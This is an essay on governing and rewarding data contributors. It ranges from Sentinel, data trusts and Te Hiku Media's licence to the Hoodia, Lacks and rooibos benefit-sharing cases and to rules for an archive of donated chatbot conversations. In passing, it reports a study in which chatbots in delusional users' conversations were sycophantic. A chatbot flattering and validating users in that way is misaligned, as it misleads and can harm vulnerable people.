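The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors the safety of medicines with its Sentinel System, which leaves patients' records with the insurers and health systems that already hold them. These organisations arrange their records in a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre sends each of them the same program. They run it on their own computers, check the output and return mostly totals.

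An early version of the system helped assess the bleeding risk of dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010. After the approval, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The reports could not show whether bleeding was more common than with warfarin, the older drug, because doctors may be quicker to report problems with a new medicine. The insurers' records, which also covered patients who had not bled, suggested that it was no more common.

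Patients don't consent to these queries, because American law treats the queries as public health work. By the definitions used here, the patients are research subjects, however well the system protects their privacy.

Totals can also reveal private facts about individuals. Suppose a researcher asks an archive how many donors in Leeds have discussed self-harm, and the answer is 12. She then asks how many of them are not midwives, and the answer is 11. If she knows that the archive includes only one midwife from Leeds, she can tell that this midwife has discussed self-harm. Refusing to report groups smaller than ten would not have prevented this, since both answers are above ten.

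The archive could add a random number, say between −5 and 5, to each answer. The two answers might then be 9 and 14, which reveal much less about the midwife, while a count of 2,000 would hardly change. But if the archive used a new random number each time, someone could ask the same question hundreds of times and average the numbers out. The archive therefore also has to limit the number of questions or return the same altered answer each time.

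Queries work best when researchers already know what to count. The team that studied delusional conversations could not have developed its categories from totals.

### Cooperatives and trusts

MIDATA, a nonprofit cooperative founded in Switzerland in 2015, lets people keep copies of their health data in an account and decide project by project whether to share them. An ethics committee reviews the projects. Anyone who buys a share becomes a member with one vote, however much data they contribute.

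Researchers have used MIDATA for several medical studies, including one in which thousands of people recorded their pollen allergies in an app, but it is still tiny compared with UK Biobank. People can also open an account without becoming members, so some contributors have no vote on how the cooperative is run. Even so, members' votes and each person's control over their own data complement each other well. If a majority of members voted to work with drug companies, those who disagreed could keep their own data out.

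Few people want to assess every study that asks for their data. In a data trust, trustees would do this for them, with a legal duty to put the beneficiaries' interests first. In 2019 Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed letting people choose among many trusts with different policies. A cautious person could join one that refuses all commercial use, and someone with a rare disease could join one that shares data widely.

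There is little evidence of how well data trusts work, because hardly any have operated at scale. The most famous proposal came from Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, which wanted to build a district full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront. In 2018 it suggested that an independent trust govern the data. Critics objected that the company was designing the body that would supervise it. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in 2020, citing economic uncertainty, so nobody found out whether the trust would have restrained the company. It is also unclear in many countries whether trustees can legally exercise someone else's data rights.

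### Community authority

Individual control doesn't address harm to a group, as in the Havasupai case. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in response to earlier principles that encourage scientists to make data easy to find and reuse. Under the CARE principles, Indigenous peoples should also benefit from data about them and have authority over its use. The principles don't specify who exercises that authority or how.

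Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, organised the collection of Māori speech mentioned earlier and describes itself as the guardian of the data rather than the owner. Its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship, requires anyone who wants to use the recordings to ask permission, respect Māori customs and show that the project will benefit Māori. The local *iwi* (tribes) own the station, so a speaker who objects to a decision can take it up with people who answer to her own community.

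The broadcaster Te Hiku Media has built a speech recognition system that, by its own account, transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy, so restricting access to its recordings didn't prevent useful technology. But a licence binds only those who need the licensed recordings. OpenAI trained its speech recognition system Whisper on audio from the internet, including more than 1,000 hours labelled as Māori, without asking Te Hiku Media. Similarly, strict rules for an archive of donated conversations protect the donors but can't stop a chatbot company from using its own copy.

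### Rules for an archive of chatbot conversations

In August 2026 the Center for Humane Technology called for independent repositories of donated conversations. It mentioned UK Biobank and Sentinel as precedents but did not propose rules for access. It said researchers would need to follow the same anonymous user over many sessions, know which features (such as memory) were switched on, and link the conversations to information such as age, health scores or loneliness. Each of these would make the archive more useful but would also make donors easier to identify.

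UK Biobank's committee is probably the best starting point among existing models, because researchers will need to read conversations and donors can't assess hundreds of applications. But donors should have seats on it. The committee should judge applicants by their plans and security rather than by whether they work at a university, since AlgorithmWatch and The Markup made useful discoveries and neither is a university. Applicants without an ethics board would need independent review from another body. The archive could publish a short description of each approved study and give donors, say, three weeks to keep their conversations out of it. If many did, the study would lose some of its value, but the researchers could report how many had refused.

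It is harder to decide whether chatbot companies should have access. Only they can repair their products, and someone who donates after a bad experience may want the developer to see what happened. But a company could also use conversations with lonely people to learn what keeps them talking. Instead of giving companies access, the archive could replay donated conversations to a company's model, as the delusion researchers suggested, and send back only the results. If the model runs on the company's computers, though, the archive must still send the conversations there. To protect privacy, the company would have to supply a copy of the model that runs inside the archive, or accept an enforceable ban on keeping the text. The archive should also hold back some conversations from each round of testing, or companies will learn to do well on the familiar ones.

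Training models on the conversations needs its own rule because it is hard to reverse. If a team trains a small program to recognise delusional messages, uses it inside the archive and deletes it afterwards, that is much like any other analysis. But the archive should require donors' separate permission before anyone trains a commercial chatbot on their conversations. Since models can memorise passages of their training data, the archive should treat any model trained on the conversations as a copy of them and control who receives it.

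Before publication, someone should check quotations for details that would let a donor's friends recognise her. Researchers can paraphrase most passages and ask the donor about long quotations. But the archive should not be able to change a paper's conclusions, because a company that funded the archive, or donors who disliked how the paper portrayed them, might then suppress unfavourable findings. A fairer remedy is to let a donors' group publish a response next to the paper.

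Before it accepts any conversations, the archive should decide what will happen to them if it closes. It could name a successor, such as a national archive, that agrees in advance to the same rules, and set aside enough money for the transfer. If the successor backs out, the archive should delete the conversations by default. Donors should have time to remove their conversations before any transfer, and an outside body should check the deletions, as state regulators can with 23andMe. A privacy policy alone is weak protection because it can include an exception for a sale, as Character.AI's did. It would be safer for a charity to hold the conversations under terms that forbid selling them, and for no company ever to own them. A bankruptcy court might still have to decide how far those terms bind creditors.

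### Open or restricted?

Restricted access makes mistakes harder to find. The study of 19 delusional chat histories gives two different figures for how often the chatbots were sycophantic. Anyone could recount if the conversations were public, but they are not, so outsiders have to wait for the researchers to explain the difference. Open data also lets people whom no committee would admit, including students and amateurs, notice what others have missed.

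The case against open release is that it is permanent and that the conversations may become easier to identify as models improve. Even with approved researchers, every extra copy adds risk. Suppose each person with a copy has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any given year, and the leaks are independent:

Chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999^(number of copies × number of years)

If each copy of a dataset has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking each year, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is about 18% with 20 copies and over 99% with 500. The 0.1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a careful committee isn't enough if it sends out files. UK Biobank used to let researchers download data and now generally makes them work on its own online platform. That reduces the number of copies, though a platform that everyone uses is also a more attractive target for hackers.

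Restricted access with compulsory checking seems the better choice for most donated conversations. The archive could require every team to leave its code and labels on the platform, and it could pay a second team to repeat the most important analyses. It could publish the labels without the text when the labels can't identify anyone. Because the committee that reviews applications may be tempted to turn away researchers who would embarrass it, the archive should also publish the reasons for refusals and let applicants appeal to someone else.

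Donors willing to make their conversations public could still do so. The public conversations would probably be more often about everyday topics such as recipes and less often about private ones such as divorce, so results from them might not hold for the private conversations. Researchers with access to the full archive could run the same analysis on both sets and report how much the results differ.

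### Who speaks for the donors?

Unlike the Havasupai and the iwi behind Te Hiku Media, people who use chatbots generally have no long-established ways of making decisions together. The Human Line Project can speak for members who feel harmed by AI, but someone who credits a chatbot with getting her through a bereavement may want the opposite rules. Donors who volunteer for a committee also tend to have spare time or strong opinions. An archive could choose some donor representatives by lot and let organised groups nominate others, without claiming that either set represents all users.

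Discussion will not make everyone agree. In one study from *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), 28 Montréal residents rated and ranked images of streets by criteria such as accessibility and inclusivity, partly in small groups. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but disagreements remained. They agreed more about some easily visible features than about whether a street was inclusive.

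Mushkani also worked with 30 community organisations for two years to collect 37,710 comparisons between images, and used them to adjust an image generator. Residents then made 2,100 judgments of the original and adjusted versions. They favoured the adjusted version in 700 cases, the original in 300, and neither in 1,100. Residents therefore preferred the adjusted version in only a third of all judgments, but leaving out the neutral answers would raise that figure to 70%. Mushkani argues that cities should record such disagreement and indifference and take them into account, rather than treat them as errors in the data.

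An archive could publish minority opinions with each decision, but it would still have to decide. Many disputes don't need a single answer. If 60% of donors would let companies test models on their conversations, the archive can use those conversations and leave out the rest. The archive needs a common decision when the outcome affects everyone, for example when choosing a successor or approving a study that could damage a whole religious group's reputation. An ordinary majority is enough for choices that donors can later reverse. For choices they can't reverse, such as approving that kind of study, the archive should require a larger majority and the agreement of representatives from the group at risk.

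This gives a few representatives a lot of power, and they may block research that many members of their group would welcome. The archive could limit their power by requiring them to give reasons and by asking a random sample of donors from the group whether they agree. It would still have no good way to consult the husbands, children and colleagues who appear in the conversations. The committee could appoint someone to argue on their behalf and at least ask, before a study began, how it might affect them.

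## What should contributors get in return?

People who donate conversations to an archive and help run it get influence in return, but most donors will never sit on a committee. Benefit sharing, which can take several forms, gives contributors or their community part of what the research yields.

| Return | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $5 for a ChatGPT history | Low pay looks exploitative, and any pay may attract cheats |
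| Credit | Co-authorship of a paper | Donors of private conversations may need to stay anonymous |
| Findings | A summary of the results | A result about one person may be wrong or upsetting |
| Access | Free use of a tool built with the data | The tool may never exist, or may not suit the contributors |
| Revenue | A percentage of royalties | There may be no revenue, and someone has to divide it |
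| Influence | A vote on the next research question | It takes time, which many contributors don't have |

Fair pay depends on what the money is for. The 300 people who sold their ChatGPT histories for $5 each handed over an average of 460 conversations, so they got about a cent per conversation. Five dollars is reasonable for the few minutes it takes to request and upload a file, but very little for up to three years of someone's questions about health and money.

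Crediting contributors takes almost no effort, yet researchers often don't do it. Birhane and colleagues note that more than 49,000 crowdworkers in 167 countries checked the pictures in ImageNet, and that papers about such datasets often don't discuss the people who did this work. Reporting general findings to contributors is also easy. Personal results need more care, because researchers who shared the results of a program that labels messages as delusional with 78% accuracy would wrongly tell some donors that they had been deluded.

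### The San and Hoodia

The San, an Indigenous people of southern Africa, have long eaten a succulent called Hoodia to stave off hunger. In 1997 South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) patented the plant's appetite-suppressing ingredients. It licensed the patent to a British company, Phytopharm, which then made a deal with the drug company Pfizer. Nobody told the San, as Wynberg explains in *Hot air over Hoodia*. The CSIR had told Phytopharm that the San "no longer existed", although there were about 100,000 of them.

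Rachel Wynberg, a South African researcher, came across the patent and helped alert the San and the press. Under an agreement signed in 2003, the San would get 6% of the royalties that the CSIR received from Phytopharm, and 8% of the payments it received when the product reached certain stages of development. They would get no share of the companies' own profits. If a diet pill had sold for $100 million a year and the CSIR had received 5% of that, the San would have received $300,000 a year, or 0.3% of sales.

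The San's lawyer expected them to receive about $1.6 million in the first three or four years. But Pfizer dropped the drug in 2003, and Unilever, which took over from Pfizer, gave up in 2008 because of doubts about safety and efficacy. By 2010 the San's trust had received $100,000, about a dollar per person. Other companies sold raw Hoodia as diet pills, which the patent did not cover, and at first they paid the San nothing.

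Even this small sum was hard to distribute among people scattered across three countries. Wynberg thinks the effort distracted San organisations from more urgent needs, such as rights to land and resources. The San had also taken on the risks of drug development, since their percentage would be worth nothing if the product failed. A larger payment on signing would have suited them better.

The San's next agreement, in 2008, had better terms. It covered Zembrin, a plant extract sold for anxiety and stress. *The Rooibos Benefit Sharing Agreement* (Schroeder, Chennells and colleagues, 2019) reports that 5% of sales of the extract go into a trust, plus 1% for the use of a San logo. The San share the money equally with two other communities that had given the developer a major lead. A share of sales is easier to check than a share of one institute's royalties, and this product is actually on the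 market.

### The family of Henrietta Lacks

In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without her knowledge. She died at 31. Her cells became the first human cells to keep growing in laboratory dishes, and scientists have used them to develop the polio vaccine and much else. Johns Hopkins says it never profited from the cells, but many companies have patented ways of using them. Lacks's family got nothing for decades, and some relatives had chronic illnesses and no health insurance, according to *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks' estate over use of her cancer cells* (Witte, 2026).

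The Lacks family's first formal return was a say in who could see the full genome of the cells. German scientists had published the genome in 2013 without asking the family, although it also reveals information about Lacks's descendants. The US medical research agency, NIH, then agreed to put two family members on a six-person group that reviews requests to see the full genome. NIH also suggests wording researchers can use to thank Lacks and her family. The agreement gave the family no money and came 62 years after doctors took the cells.

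Money came later, when the estate sued several companies for profiting from cells that it called stolen. It settled with Thermo Fisher Scientific in 2023 and with Novartis in 2026, but both settlements are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they were generous. Cases against two other companies were still active in March 2026.

### PXE International

Sharon and Patrick Terry bargained before the research was finished. In 1994 their two children were diagnosed with pseudoxanthoma elasticum (PXE), a rare genetic disease that hardens tissue in the skin, eyes and arteries and can cause loss of vision. After the diagnosis, one researcher took the family's blood, and then another asked for more. Sharon Terry told him to get it from the first researcher, and learned that the two were competitors.

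The couple founded a patient group, PXE International, and collected samples from affected people around the world. *Disease advocacy organizations catalyze translational research* (Terry, 2013) describes the collection as the first blood and tissue bank owned by lay people. Researchers could use it only if they agreed to the group's rules on sharing data. The Terrys also read genetic test results in a laboratory at night.

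The gene's discovery was published in 2000, and four years later Sharon Terry became one of five inventors named on the patent. Her four colleagues assigned their rights to the University of Hawaii, which let PXE International take the lead in licensing, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Patient group awarded gene patent*. The group wanted control so that tests would be cheap and researchers could use the gene freely. It only partly succeeded, because the disease has many different mutations and a test that had to search the whole gene might have cost up to $3,000.

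Families affected by Canavan disease, another inherited disorder, had no such agreement when they gave tissue and money to a researcher. The researcher's employer, Miami Children's Hospital, then patented the gene and charged for tests. The Terrys did better because they controlled samples that researchers still needed. The San and the Lackses could negotiate only after others had what they wanted. People who donate conversations will likewise have most of their bargaining power before they upload anything.

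They couldn't copy the patent, but a contract that sets conditions on access would serve a similar purpose. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring human gene, and a chat history isn't an invention either.

### Four language projects

Birhane and colleagues quote a French poster from 1968 that conjugates "to participate" through I, you, he and we, and ends with "they profit". Volunteers have built several large datasets for language technology and have profited to very different degrees.

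Masakhane, the African translation community, gave its contributors authorship. Its main paper, from 2020, lists 48 named authors after the symbol ∀, which means "for all" in mathematics and represents the whole community. Authorship is valuable to a student who wants a research career, but less so to someone who only wanted a translation tool that works in her language. The members who became researchers probably gained most, at least at first. Companies can also use the published results.

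Aya was a project of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere. Nearly 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries wrote or edited about 204,000 examples of requests and answers in 65 languages. The paper on the dataset has 33 authors, so most contributors did not get authorship. Cohere released the dataset and the first Aya model openly in 2024. It later trained its Aya 23 models partly on the volunteers' work and released them under a licence that forbids commercial use. Speakers of neglected languages got better models, but Cohere probably gained most, because it also got a reputation for multilingual AI and kept the right to sell the later models.

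In OpenAssistant, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations to train an open alternative to ChatGPT. They produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and earned points on a leaderboard. The organisers released everything in 2023 for anyone to use. Researchers at the University of Washington soon trained a family of chatbots, Guanaco, on fewer than 10,000 of the examples. The release mainly benefited developers like them, who could not afford to buy such data. Some of the volunteers were developers too. Of the 226 who answered a survey, 89% were men, and the median age was 26.

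Mozilla's Common Voice asks volunteers to read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings. It places the recordings in the public domain, so a company can use them in a product without paying or crediting anyone. The chip maker Nvidia gave the project $1.5 million in 2021, but it could have used the data without giving anything. Makers of speech technology have probably gained most. But for speakers of a language that companies ignore, a free dataset may be the only way to get a speech recogniser. Te Hiku Media, which had the skills to build its own recogniser, kept its Māori recordings out of the public domain.

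Nobody has measured these gains, so any ranking of them is a judgment. The open licences also had a drawback that contributors could not see when they joined. They let a trillion-dollar company use the data on the same terms as a student, and the company can do more with it.

### Should contributors be paid?

Critics of unpaid contributions argue that volunteers give a company free labour when they do work it would otherwise have to hire someone to do. Sloane and colleagues want companies to compensate this labour. The argument is strongest when the product is profitable and nobody would do the task for fun.

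Paying contributors doesn't by itself make the work fair. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 US data workers by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, 86% worried about paying their bills and a quarter relied on public assistance. The union has an interest in such results, and the sample was not random, but individual workers have described similar problems.

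Some of these accounts appear in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025), a study based on 12 interviews. "Fiona", a content moderator, was told at her job interview that the work might be "slightly challenging". She then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. She and her colleagues had nightmares and suicidal thoughts. She did not realise that her work was also training an AI system. "Katie" labelled images on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. She stopped when a task involved tagging photographs of border crossings, because she realised someone might use her work for a purpose she opposed.

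People wary of paying contributors make three arguments. The first is that money attracts careless or fabricated answers, a problem chatbots have made much worse. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that about a third of the people they surveyed on the paid platform Prolific admitted to using AI for open-ended questions. The political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that answers whole surveys, and it passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive people or bots. Running it cost about five cents per survey, so if a survey pays $1.50, a cheat using such a program would keep $1.45.

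Westwood showed that this can happen but didn't measure how often it does. Still, the problem is serious for alignment research, because a company that pays for human opinions could end up training its model on another model's output. Not paying contributors would only partly help. OpenAssistant had to tell its volunteers not to submit answers from ChatGPT, and people with a political motive might flood a vote on a chatbot's rules even without pay.

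Another argument is that pay can press poor people into taking risks. Scott Halpern and colleagues tested this in 2021 by randomly offering patients different sums to join real clinical trials. In a trial on quitting smoking, enrolment rose from 22% with no payment to 47% with $500. They found no sign that the money made people disregard the risks or mainly swayed the poor. However, the trials were not very dangerous, and patients who enrol once are in a different position from people who rely on regular tasks to pay their rent.

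Katie's experience suggests how pay can weaken consent in data work. She said most workers on Mechanical Turk skip long consent forms because "time is money". Lower pay would only make them hurry more. It would be better to pay people for reading time and let them refuse a task without losing income. "Falen", a clinician who labels therapy sessions for a mental health company, can ask for a different session when one is too upsetting, and she was happy with her job.

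The remaining argument is that pay changes why people take part. In an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, Israeli school pupils collected for charity door to door. Unpaid pupils collected 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for those promised 1% of the takings and 219 for those promised 10%. The small rewards may have led pupils to see collecting as a badly paid job rather than a good deed. But in 2013 Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of blood donation and found that 18 of 19 rewards had increased donations.

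The evidence supports paying for assigned work, especially if it is long or distressing, and paying by the hour so that nobody gains by rushing. When people contribute because they care about the question, researchers could cover their expenses and offer a fee they can decline or give to charity. Refusing to pay anyone would mostly exclude people who can't afford to work for nothing.

### The burden on contributors and go-betweens

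Some returns create more work for the people who receive them. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed researchers, developers, activists and data workers, three of each. They call them secondary stakeholders because they influence AI systems without a direct contract with one. In their framework, participation is meaningful only if people first have enough information, then a real chance to refuse, and then some power over the result.

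"Sabrina", a volunteer moderator who called herself "a reluctant participant", knew that AI companies trained models on the forum she looked after. But her only way to withhold her work was to abandon a community she cared about.

Katie and Fiona became activists after their bad experiences. Katie found that speaking up for data workers took a lot of time and energy, and Fiona set up a support group for former moderators. Both valued the chance to tell their stories at research conferences. But such invitations can leave people with the job of explaining the harm done to them, often while they are still dealing with it. An organiser who wants a data worker's advice should treat and pay her as a consultant.

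Go-betweens face different demands. "Sean", who develops farming tools, met farmers who feared that AI would disrupt their way of working, so he asked agricultural advisers to mediate. "Spencer", who builds tools for public services, needed long conversations with the people on the ground and wanted project timelines that allowed for them. "Maddie" trained models on public datasets and could not contact the people whose words were in them. She wrote articles explaining how language models work, but this felt "hollow" because she did not know whether those people would ever read them.

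Ajmani and colleagues recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, which probably attracted people with grievances. They also call themselves well-intentioned practitioners, the same flattering label they give the researchers and developers in the study. Twelve interviews can't show how common these burdens are, but they do reveal work that project budgets tend to leave out, such as the afternoons an adviser spent with nervous farmers.

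### When a contribution is one of millions

A share of revenue seems the fairest return for data used to train a profitable model, but each person's share is hard to determine. The obvious method, retraining the model without a person's data and measuring how much worse it gets, can undervalue contributions that overlap. Suppose that Ana and Ben each donate a text explaining the same rare disease, and that a chatbot earns $100 by answering questions about it, which it couldn't do without at least one of the texts. If the company removes either text, the chatbot can still learn from the other and earn the same $100, so by this method each contribution appears to be worth nothing.

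The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this result by averaging over every order in which people could have joined:

- If Ana joins first, she adds $100.
- If she joins after Ben, she adds $0.
- Her average is ($100 + $0) ÷ 2 = $50, and so is Ben's.

To calculate this exactly, the company would need to know what the model would earn with every possible combination of contributors. With 30 contributors there are 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and each would require training a separate model. Researchers have developed ways to estimate a document's influence without retraining, but the estimates are rough for large models. They also don't measure how much of the income comes from data rather than from engineers, chips or advertising.

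Even if each contributor's share could be calculated perfectly, paying it might not be worthwhile. If a company set aside $1 billion for a billion contributors, each would get an average of one dollar, and sending it could cost almost as much.

Several arrangements avoid the need to work out how much each contribution improved a model. Researchers can pay people for their time when they contribute, whatever the data turn out to be worth. They can publish the findings and release tests that anyone may use. A company can pay a flat sum per item, as Anthropic agreed to do in 2025 when it settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book.

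An industry can also pay a levy. Rooibos is a South African plant sold worldwide as tea, and its use goes back to the San and the Khoi, another Indigenous people. By 2019 it had been on sale for about 150 years, so nobody could have traced each product to the people whose knowledge led to it. Under an agreement signed that year, companies that process rooibos pay 1.5% of the price of the unprocessed leaves. The government gives half to a San trust and half to a Khoi trust, which shares its half with small farmers in the region where rooibos grows. Because the tea was already selling, the communities did not have to wait for a product as they had with Hoodia. The first payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand.

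The negotiations took nine years. Schroeder and colleagues, some of whom took part, report that the San Council could afford only one or two staff and that its lawyer did most of the work for free. The council and its Khoi counterpart avoided one likely quarrel by agreeing early to split any money equally.

A similar levy on chatbot companies would not require identifying anyone's contribution. At 0.1%, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would pay $10 million. Chatbot users have no councils to receive the money, so it could fund independent testing, datasets in neglected languages and archives of donated conversations. Contributors could decide how to spend part of it, which would give them influence over what researchers study next. But few companies would volunteer to pay. The rooibos industry questioned whether it owed anything, and negotiated under a South African law that requires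 companies to share the benefits of traditional knowledge.
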